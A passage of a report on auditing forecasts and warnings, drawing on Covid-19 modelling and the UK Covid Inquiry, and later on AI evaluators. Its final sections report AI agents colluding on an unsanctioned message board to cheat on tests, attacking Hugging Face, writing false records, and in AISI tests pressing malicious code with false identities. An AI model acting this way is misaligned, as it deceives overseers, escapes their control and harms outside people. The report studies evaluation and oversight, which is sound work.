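The government also corrected a shorter-term projection, from up to 1,500 deaths a day in early December to just under 1,000, according to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*. The Independent reported that Vallance told MPs he regretted any concern the presentation of the worst case might have caused. Ed Humpherson, the head of the statistics regulator, wrote to Vallance on 5 November. In *Transparency of data related to COVID-19* (Humpherson, 2020), he asked governments to publish a model's outputs, methods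 and key assumptions whenever they referred to it in public. An auditor needs to know a scenario's assumptions to check whether they held.

### The Omicron scenarios

In its statement of 15 December, the modelling group SPI-M-O (2021) reported that the Omicron variant was doubling about every two days in Britain. Streicher and colleagues note that the group projected a peak of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day in England if restrictions stayed the same. The government did not change them, and deaths peaked at 202 a day.

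Streicher and colleagues argue that a scenario becomes a forecast once its conditions come true, so auditors can score this one as a failure. The principle is sound, but the restrictions were only one of the conditions. SPI-M-O (2021) explained in a second statement, on 19 December, that neither of its two models was meant to predict how people would react to the risk.

People do seem to have reacted. In *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, Keeling and Dyson (2024) reviewed their Warwick University group's projections and found that Omicron's daily growth advantage over the previous variant fell from about 0.4 to 0.2 around 13 December in all seven regions of England. Without that fall, they estimate, hospital admissions would have peaked at about 27,000 a day, even given what they later learned about the variant. They also attribute the lower peak to shorter infections,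 milder illness and a surge in booster vaccinations.

This is a partial defence. Keeling and Dyson were assessing their own group's work, and they can't tell how much of the change came from fear of Omicron, the government's new rules of 8 December or Christmas, which everyone knew was coming. The change began before the statement of 15 December, so that statement can't have caused it, though earlier warnings might have. A minister deciding whether to add restrictions needed a forecast of what would happen without them, including how people would probably behave, and the modellers did not offer one.

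They had good reason to be unsure of the peak. In a standard epidemic model, early data reveal the growth rate r but not how long people stay infectious (ρ), what share of the population can catch the disease (S₀) or what share of infections lead to hospital (μ). The largest share of people infected at one time is

S₀ × [rρ − ln(1 + rρ)] / (1 + rρ),

and the number needing hospital is also proportional to μ. Halving either S₀ or μ halves the hospital peak without changing the early growth rate, so two very different epidemics can look the same at first. Keeling and Dyson conclude that nobody could have predicted the peak reliably in early December.

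Although the peak was uncertain, some figures could still be less plausible than others. SPI-M-O wrote that it could not assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. At the time, Streicher had used South African data to estimate a worst case equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England. He and his colleagues also compare the upper limits for deaths and hospital admissions, which together imply that 60% of patients would die, compared with 16% in the previous wave. If those two limits belonged to the same scenario, somebody could have questioned it before the outcome was known.

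The journalist Fraser Nelson asked Medley why the group had not shown a scenario in which Omicron was mild. Medley replied that "We generally model what we are asked to model" and that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, Nelson took this to mean that ministers might never see the most likely outcome. An article in The Spectator Australia defending the modelling said the teams had told the government about the best cases as well as the worst.

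Both accounts are partly true. The statement of 19 December included scenarios in which Omicron was only 10% or 20% as severe as its predecessor, but Keeling and Dyson admit that these were largely supplementary and that the main results did not fully reflect them. Cases were growing fast enough to make it reasonable to warn that hospitals might be overwhelmed, but it was less reasonable to publish a range of outcomes without saying how likely any of them were, and the lower end of that range turned out to be three times the actual peak.

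A range can also be correct but too wide to be useful. In July 2021 the same advisers projected a peak of between 100 and 10,000 hospital admissions a day, and the actual peak was about 1,000. The interval score, where lower is better, penalises both width and error. For a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. If the July range was meant to contain 90% of outcomes, it scores 9,900. A range of 500 to 900 would have missed the outcome but scored 2,400.

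Lists of failed projections are selective because they leave out the accurate ones. For example, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* that hospital data up to September 2021 mostly stayed within the 95% ranges of Warwick's projections for the end of lockdown.

### Scoring a scenario when its assumptions held

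The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub made the most thorough attempt to score scenarios fairly. Between February 2021 and November 2022, it published 14 rounds of projections for 3 to 12 months ahead. Most rounds created four scenarios by combining high and low levels of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the spread of a new variant. Four to nine teams made projections for each scenario.

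In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked the scenarios' assumptions. They had data to check 19 of the 28 pairs of high and low assumed levels, and the true value fell between the two levels in 14 of those 19. They could not check the assumptions about restrictions and people's compliance, which warnings are most likely to affect.

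They then removed the 79 weeks, out of 400, that came after an unexpected variant had become dominant. On average, these variants became dominant 22 weeks into a round. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario closest to what had happened, or two when they couldn't choose between them. This left only about 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

They then scored the surviving projections. The combined projection's 95% ranges contained about 79% of the outcomes, compared with roughly 40% for a typical individual model. On a score that averages the interval penalty over many ranges, the combined projection beat a no-change baseline by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. It did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, but those used much more recent data. It also predicted only 24% of the periods in which the epidemic was growing.

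Howerton and colleagues also tested their own method. If the models were good and the selection was sound, projections from the chosen scenarios and weeks should have been the most accurate. This was true in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some projections were accurate even though their assumptions were wrong.

Another weakness of the method is that the evaluators chose the closest scenario after seeing what happened. An auditor can reduce the risk of favouritism by writing the selection rule before the outcome is known. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the old models with the true values of the assumptions might be a better test. This is hard for epidemics but much easier for software.

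### Warnings that no disaster followed

In early 1976 a new influenza virus killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an American army base, and infected more than 200 others. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people. Federal health officials warned of "a strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic, and in March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The virus never spread beyond the base. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials halted the programme in December, after reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis.

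The government asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticise the experts' overconfidence in theories built on little evidence. They also fault officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it, and for not planning to reconsider if the virus failed to spread.

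The original warning was reasonable. If such an outbreak has a 10% chance of starting a pandemic, nine in ten warnings like it will be false alarms, but preparing may still be worthwhile. The warning became less reasonable as months passed without new outbreaks. If the experts had given a probability with an expiry date, they would have had to reassess the risk before the injections began in October.

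In 2009 another new influenza virus did spread around the world. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in June, and in July the British government published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. By the following spring, Britain had counted 457 deaths. A committee of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. But a British review led by Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, found the country's response proportionate. A WHO review chaired by Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the WHO for having no good measure of severity.

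Part of the dispute came from scoring two predictions as one. The virus spread worldwide as predicted, but it did not prove very deadly. The fear that it would was reasonable in the early months, when doctors mostly saw the sickest patients and nobody knew how many mild cases there were. The death toll also took years to estimate. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but in 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated the true number at between 151,700 and 575,400.

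### When an AI developer acts on a warning

An evaluator that warns a developer should log at least two predictions, one for the model as it stands and one for the model with the proposed fix. For example, an institute might give outside testers a 40% chance of defeating a model's safeguards within 30 days if the developer changes nothing, and a 5% chance if it adds a particular filter. The entry should describe the filter precisely, because the developer may adopt a weaker version. The institute could also make an unconditional forecast, which would require estimating how likely the developer is to act on the warning.

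If the developer adds the filter, the auditor scores the 5% forecast against what happens after release. The 40% forecast was for a release without the filter, which never took place, so the auditor needs other evidence to score it.

The best substitute for the outcome a warning prevented is often a test of the unpatched model. Epidemiologists can't rerun a winter without a lockdown, but a developer can keep a copy of the old version and let testers attack it in a sealed environment. The testers should have the same time and tools as outsiders would have had, and should not know which version they are attacking. If an evaluator issues 20 warnings, each giving a 40% chance of failure, about eight of the unpatched models should fail. If three or fewer do, the auditor has good reason to think the warnings were exaggerated, because accurate warnings would produce so few failures less than one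 time in fifty.

The auditor can also replay real attacks. If the filter blocks 500 suspicious requests in its first month, testers can send the same requests to the unpatched version and count how many get a dangerous answer. This covers what real users tried, but it would miss anyone who didn't try because they expected the filter to stop them. Developers would have to store the requests securely and protect the users' privacy.

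Neither test can show whether criminals would have caused real damage. An auditor can judge that better by looking at what happens when other developers release similar models without the fix. Open-weight models now trail closed ones in cyber ability by only months, so it may be possible to roughly test an evaluator's warning about a closed model within a year. This comparison is also the main option when a developer withholds a model. It is imperfect because the original warning may have given defenders time to repair their systems. If the later model does no harm, the auditor should check whether defenders made such repairs.

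Repeat tests are also useful for checking the fix. A filter that works in January may fail in June, after attackers have learned new methods, and a single test before release would miss the change.

An auditor who finds no substitute should mark the forecast for the unchanged model as void. Scoring only the warnings that developers ignored would be unfair, because developers probably act on the most convincing ones. Suppose an institute issues 100 warnings at 50%, and 50 of the models would cause harm if nobody intervened. Developers fix 50 models, including 40 of the harmful ones. Only 10 of the 50 they leave alone cause harm, so a perfectly calibrated institute appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5. To avoid this, the auditor can test the unpatched versions of a random sample of all 100 models.

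## Separating bad advice from bad use of advice

An accurate warning can still fail if its readers misunderstand it or do nothing. Advice passes through several stages between the evidence and the decision, often handled by different people, so an auditor has to find the stage that failed before scoring anyone. The examples below come from the UK's public Covid-19 Inquiry.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
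|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Advisers lack the data they need | Limited testing hid how far the virus had spread by March 2020 |
| Estimate | Advisers draw the wrong conclusion | Scientists thought they could control the epidemic precisely without a lockdown |
| Wording | The written advice does not convey the estimate | Advisers passed on a realistic fatality estimate as a worst case |
| Understanding | The decision-maker misreads the advice | Ministers took scenarios for forecasts |
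| Action | The decision-maker acts too late or not at all | Advisers told the Welsh Government on 5 October 2020 that it needed more restrictions, and its "firebreak" began on 23 October |

Auditors can't tell from the outcome alone whether the advice or the use of it was at fault. If an evaluator wrongly calls a dangerous AI model safe and the developer withholds it for commercial reasons, no one is harmed, but the advice was still bad. If a developer ignores a sound warning, the harm that follows should not count against the evaluator.

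Decision-makers also affect the early stages, because they pay for the data and choose the questions. Public Health England, the agency that tracked outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million in 2019–20. Patrick Vallance told the Inquiry that years of cuts to its science budget must have limited what it could do. Ministers who set such budgets are partly responsible when a lack of data later weakens estimates.

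### What the Inquiry found about the advisers

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) report covers planning before the pandemic. The Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. As the BBC summarised it, officials planned for a mild disease whose spread was inevitable, and this led to the untested policy of lockdown. Their strategy, written in 2011, focused on influenza. Hallett concluded that groupthink had weakened the advice, and that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge it. She recommended, among other things, "red teams" of outsiders to question official plans.

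The second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), covers decisions during the pandemic and is more favourable to the scientists. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the main channel for scientific advice, met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett judged that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure, but she also found several weaknesses.

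SAGE had no systematic way of choosing its experts, and Vallance, who chaired it, admitted a tendency to appoint people who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol University, told the Inquiry that Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling group, SPI-M-O, and that this made its advice less robust. Neil Ferguson of Imperial disagreed, pointing out in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that no other country involved so many modelling groups. But he wrote that in February 2020 only those two institutions had well-developed models of how restrictions would affect the virus, which supports part of Danon's complaint.

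Ministers were partly to blame for the delay in the scientists' advice because they did not say clearly what they wanted to achieve or what they would rule out. John Edmunds, another modeller, said that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he didn't know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ferguson thinks SAGE might have concluded a little sooner that the country had to suppress the virus if it had known from the start that ministers would not let hospitals be overwhelmed.

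The advisers also recognised the spread of the virus late. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as they had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. Poor data explain much of this error, but not all. The BBC reports that Vallance said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. Containment had failed by 12 March, but Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon it, as Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*. That was a policy judgement that more testing would not necessarily have changed.

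### Lost dissent and misleading labels

SAGE's official written advice was its minutes, which gave a consensus view, left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have distinguished high from low confidence from the beginning. The consensus format was a response to a 2010 review by Deirdre Hine, who recommended after the swine flu pandemic that ministers be given a single, unified statement of the science.

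Minutes of this kind make groupthink hard to diagnose. Ferguson does not believe SAGE suffered from it, but he can see how the minutes might give that impression. Someone who has only the minutes can't tell whether the scientists really agreed or the secretariat left out their disagreements, and so can't tell whether a fault lay in the estimate or in its wording.

Ferguson's account of the fatality estimate shows how wording can weaken good advice. On 11 February 2020, his centre at Imperial published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die. SPI-M-O wanted comparable results from other groups, so it did not report an estimate until after 1 March. SAGE then compromised by adopting Imperial's figure as its "reasonable worst case". Ferguson thinks this may have contributed to the slow response, because people regard a worst case as unlikely. The 0.9% that his team used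 in *Report 9* that March was close to the 1.0% that the centre later estimated for the start of England's first wave.

Hallett accepted an estimate that the consensus process delayed advice by at most two days, and considered the delay worthwhile. But the estimate appears to cover only the time needed to agree on a statement. In Ferguson's example, waiting for other groups to confirm a result took at least 19 days.

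An official risk rating may have caused a similar misunderstanding. On 21 February the government's advisers on new respiratory viruses still rated the risk as "moderate". Ferguson, who was one of them, explains that the rating measured the current risk of infection in Britain and that the evidence fitted the definition. Nine days earlier he had said on a BBC radio programme that the world was in the early stages of a lethal pandemic. The rating could be correct by its own definition and still mislead a minister who took it as a judgement of the overall danger.

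Ministers also struggled with some of the science. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Ferguson now thinks infections were doubling roughly every four days in mid-March, which means they more than tripled in a week. Someone who didn't understand this would underestimate how many more infections a delay would cause. SAGE's members rarely heard how ministers had used their advice, which one member said seemed to disappear "into a black hole", so they had little chance to correct such mistakes.

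### Who should have been surprised?

In 2020 Nikki Ikani, Aviva Guttmann and Christoph Meyer, who study intelligence and foreign policy, proposed a framework for post-mortems of surprises in European foreign policy. They ask whether decision-makers were surprised and whether they should have been. They treat surprise as a matter of degree, which depends on how sharply an event contradicts expectations, how much of it people failed to foresee, and how widely officials shared the surprise. Reviewers then judge what they could fairly have expected of officials, given how hard the event was to foresee.

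The same approach works for March 2020. The modellers had been estimating the epidemic's fatality rate since January, so its seriousness should not have surprised them. A minister who had heard only "moderate" and "worst case" had a better excuse for being surprised. The number of infections was harder to foresee because so few people were being tested. But officials knew testing was limited, so they had little reason to be reassured by a low count of confirmed cases.

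### The recommendations and the government's response

Hallett made 19 recommendations in her second report, and six of them deal directly with how governments obtain, manage or publish advice. The UK Government (2026) published its response on 25 March and said it broadly agreed with them.

| Recommendation | Government response |
|---|---|
| Make Northern Ireland's chief medical officer an independent adviser | Not for the UK government to answer |
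| Invite Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start of an emergency | Already done; their chief scientific advisers will attend as observers, or as participants where appropriate |
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | A register exists; officials will improve selection during 2026 and "explore options" for open calls |
| Publish scientific, economic and social advice, and expert groups' minutes, as early as possible | SAGE papers will appear as soon as practicable, but the government of the day will weigh the risks of publishing advice |
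| Give advisers standard terms covering their role, pay, support and security | Some support exists; officials will review the terms by 2027 |
| Set up central taskforces to commission and combine advice | Plans drafted, and key elements tested in a national exercise in autumn 2025 |

Hallett made some of her most useful proposals outside her 19 formal recommendations, and they are not in the table. She wrote that minutes should state the group's confidence and explain its uncertainties, that officials should tell scientists how their advice was used, and that decision-makers should have training in modelling. These proposals would directly address faults in wording and understanding. The government did not answer them individually, and said only that it had passed the report's other findings to policy teams.

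### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's most widely reported finding was that an earlier lockdown would have saved about 23,000 lives. The executive summary of the second report states that "modelling has established" this. In the modelling, a mandatory lockdown in England on or just after 16 March 2020, a week before the real one, reduced deaths up to 1 July by 48%.

The estimate of 23,000 lives saved comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to regional data on deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibodies, then reran it with different lockdown dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600, and locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. The 95% range for the earlier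 lockdown was 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, or about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved. Knock and colleagues also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which the estimate doesn't include.

In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, the statistics regulator, wrote to the Inquiry about the executive summary. In his letter, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, he said the wording overstated the certainty of the result and described the wrong policy. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model started both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary restrictions announced on 16 March a week earlier, so people in the model began keeping their distance on about 9 March.

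Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was "too definitive". The main report had said that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths by this amount, so the Inquiry lost the uncertainty when it shortened its own text. Connah promised stronger checks on summaries. But those checks might not have caught the mistake about voluntary restrictions, because Knock and colleagues had not stated that assumption clearly in their paper.

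The mistake could be large. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) also modelled both sets of measures starting a week earlier, and estimated that this would have prevented 74% of confirmed cases and about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. In its model, cases grew by about 21% a day until the voluntary measures took effect. Removing a week of growth at that rate divides the number of cases by 3.8, which accounts for the 74%. Moving only the lockdown would have removed a week of much slower growth, about 6% a day. A rough calculation from the paper's growth rates gives a reduction of about 40%. Knock and colleagues' figure of 23,000 would probably shrink too, but finding out by how much would require rerunning their model.

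Other critics doubt the models themselves. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact, which is a fair criticism of the summary. An article in UnHerd (2025) calls the near-halving of deaths "simply not credible" and cites a study that found countries with earlier lockdowns did not have fewer excess deaths. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the same date can be early in one country's epidemic and late in another's, and governments facing the worst outbreaks have the most reason to act quickly.

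The timing of the peak is a stronger objection. Wood, Wit and colleagues point out that deaths and intensive care occupancy had both peaked by 10 April, although officials had expected the peak between 15 and 20 April. Covid-19 deaths typically occurred about three weeks or more after infection, so infections were probably already falling nationwide when the lockdown began, as Streicher and colleagues estimated for London. That weakens the case for a mandatory lockdown more than the case for acting earlier.

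### Testimony or scored predictions?

The Inquiry mainly judged people's conduct, using testimony and documents. It heard from 166 witnesses (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025) and gathered about 180,000 relevant documents (The Irish Times, *UK Covid inquiry*, 2025). This is a good way to establish who knew what, especially when the documents are minutes and diaries written at the time. But Hallett's chapter on scientific advice does not list SAGE's estimates and compare them with what happened, so her praise for the quality of the advice, which may be deserved, is not supported by a score.

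Comparing the four UK governments gave her better evidence about their actions. All four relied heavily on SAGE, so differences in its advice can't explain most of the differences in what they did. In autumn 2020 Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while England started with weak restrictions and locked down in November. The comparison is imperfect because the nations differ in more than their policies.

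The Government Office for Science, which provides SAGE's secretariat, urged the Inquiry not to spend much effort second-guessing particular decisions with hindsight. It proposed asking whether advisers would have done better with more data and a larger testing system. That question is sensible for the evidence stage, but on its own it would leave the advisers' judgement unexamined. An auditor could examine that judgement by sampling SAGE's published minutes and scoring their estimates, such as how fast infections were doubling. Some advice cannot be checked, because Public Health Wales has no complete record of what it told the Welsh Government early in the pandemic.

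### A caveat lost before an AI release

Suppose an institute spends five days testing whether a new AI model can break into defended computer networks, and the model fails. The institute reports that its testers lacked the software tools customers will get, and it estimates a 30% chance that the released version could break in. The developer's safety team reduces the forty-page report to one slide, which reads "Independent testers found no ability to attack defended networks". The executive who approves the release sees only the slide. Two months later, criminals use the model and its tools to break into a hospital's network.

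The clearest failure was in the developer's summary. The institute had given a 30% chance to what happened, but anyone who began with the slide would blame the institute for missing the danger. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, which is poor, but a single forecast is little evidence of the institute's skill.

Small changes to the story would change who is to blame. If the institute had mentioned the missing tools only in an appendix, it would share responsibility for the wording. If the executive had read the 30% estimate and released the model anyway, the auditor would have to ask whether the expected benefits justified the risk.

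To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need the institute's test logs, its staff's individual estimates, and each draft of the report with the developer's comments. The developer would need to provide every version of the summary and everything the executive received before the decision. Minutes of the release meeting should record who attended, what they asked, and why they approved the model. The auditor would also need the released model's settings to confirm that it had the tools the institute warned about.

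Before approving a release, the executive could write down the probability of a break-in that they took from the institute's advice, and send it to the institute. This record would make it much easier to tell later whether the advice was bad or was badly used. If the executive wrote 2% and the institute had meant a different figure, the institute could also correct the misunderstanding before the model was released.

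## What the record of AI evaluators shows so far

Few public statements about AI risk are both specific enough to check and old enough for events to have tested them. The cases below come from METR, AISI and OpenAI. The sample is small and not random, since several cases are well known only because something went wrong. The cases show which kinds of statement an auditor can score, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate for any of the three organisations.

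### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

In July 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), which tested its own forecasts of how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave once people were using it.

The researchers took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. For each kind on the final list, another OpenAI model followed fixed instructions to count the replies that showed it, and the rate was the forecast. After release, they applied the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compared the two rates.

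The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and inventing facts. The researchers compared their forecasts with two others. One came from OpenAI's standard tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the 20 kinds. The other was a forecast of no change from the previous model.

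Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, there were 13 cases in which a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the standard tests did so in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Three of the standard tests' six errors were about extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe reply in the tests, so they could not predict a change. When smaller changes are included, each method predicted seven of nine directions correctly for GPT-5.4.

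The simulation was closer than the forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score, a version of the logarithmic score, was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. A high correlation is to be expected, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates.

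The average hides large successes and failures. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as its predecessor, an increase the simulation predicted almost exactly. But calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, their worst error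 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI assessed its own forecasts in this study, with its staff analysing the results and its models counting the misbehaviour. The staff registered their first forecasts on 6 March, just before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The original forecasts did slightly worse on average than a forecast of no change, and their lead over the standard tests was small enough to be due to chance.

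To their credit, the researchers published the results for both sets of forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they also corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse. An outside auditor can follow this because the forecasts, dates and scoring rule were on record.

The method is also harder for models to detect than ordinary tests, which they can often recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated ones was within a factor of 2.6 of that. An outside evaluator could use a less accurate version without OpenAI's private data. In 64% of comparisons, a simulation based on a public collection of old conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave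 more. Its predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data.

This method is likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The scored forecasts also covered ordinary chats and excluded coding agents and OpenAI's own staff, but the most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents working inside the organisations that built or tested them.

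### METR's warning and the Hugging Face break-in

In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR had concluded that agents of that kind plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

In July, agents working on cybersecurity tasks at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an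 internal OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June, accounted for about 5%.

| METR's claim in May or June | Evidence from July | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with hard tasks routinely deceive people or overstep their limits to finish them | Agents cheated, and attacked another company largely to learn how their work was scored | Held |
| METR knew of no agent taking extreme steps to gain long-term power, outside artificial scenarios | The most common motive was cheating, though some agents wanted shared infrastructure or credentials | Held, on the evidence so far |
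| Agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment | Agents organised themselves without permission, but OpenAI had started them | Depends on the definition |
| Agents of early 2026 could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep it running against a determined shutdown | Nobody has published a test of either | Cannot be settled |
| More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible "in the coming months" | The break-in fits, but nobody measured robustness | Cannot be settled |
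| OpenAI's detection of misbehaviour was a reassuring sign | Hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting several days | Failed as practical guidance |

OpenAI had given each agent permission to run, but not to communicate with the others or attack anyone, so auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the break-in counts as a rogue deployment. They could also disagree about how to score the forecast about robustness, which is why this report used it earlier as the example for a rewritten log entry.

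METR had also judged that agents were much weaker at strategy and stealth than at engineering. The July agents were well organised. They found a general way to cheat within hours, then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, but they were less good at hiding it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false records, but Greenblatt describes those that the investigators saw as easily noticed tests, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The evidence on METR's judgement is therefore mixed, and most of it concerns a model that may be more capable than those METR assessed in the spring.

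METR's reassurance about OpenAI fared worst. On 26 June METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. OpenAI had also told METR about model misbehaviour that its own monitoring had found inside the company. METR called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI’s ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", reasoning that a company able to detect and report these faults would probably also detect worse ones, such as a systematic pursuit of power.

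Less than two weeks later, the agents set up the message board that led to the attack. Agents had been using unsanctioned boards during training since May, according to an OpenAI presentation that Greenblatt cites, so the problem already existed when METR published its evaluation.

METR's statement may still be literally true, because cheating on a test is not the pursuit of power and GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the attack. METR also warned that an evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. But an official who read the reassurance would have expected OpenAI to stop its agents before hundreds of them attacked another company. An auditor should credit METR for the warning and still count the implied prediction as a failure.

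Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say why its safeguards did not prevent the attack. The investigation's agreed scope excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and OpenAI's planned repairs. Nearly all the investigators' data ended on 13 July, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller inquiries into such incidents to establish what safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's repairs would address the cause. METR thinks each inquiry could take weeks or months.

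### A judgement with no expiry date

Later the same month, agents surprised AISI in its own tests. Its staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. They gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

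AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they did not have to break out of anything. It explained that it had considered this risk acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI was implicitly predicting that agents would use the internet to download tools and would leave strangers alone. That prediction may have been sound for the models AISI had in mind at the time, but because it had no expiry date, AISI kept relying on it when testing models it had not considered.

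Setting a calendar date for the judgement to lapse might not have been enough, because AI developers release new models at irregular intervals. A judgement like this should also lapse whenever testers start using a more capable model. AISI also had public evidence that justified a review. METR had reported in May that agents routinely overstepped their limits when tasks were hard, and AISI's exercise was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed by the intended route. That mistake is only part of the explanation, because some agents also misbehaved with correct instructions.

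The log entry should have included a number for the risk, because a risk that sounds small for one test can be unacceptable across a whole programme. If AISI had accepted a 1% risk of an incident in each run, the chance of at least one incident in 122 independent runs would have been 71%.

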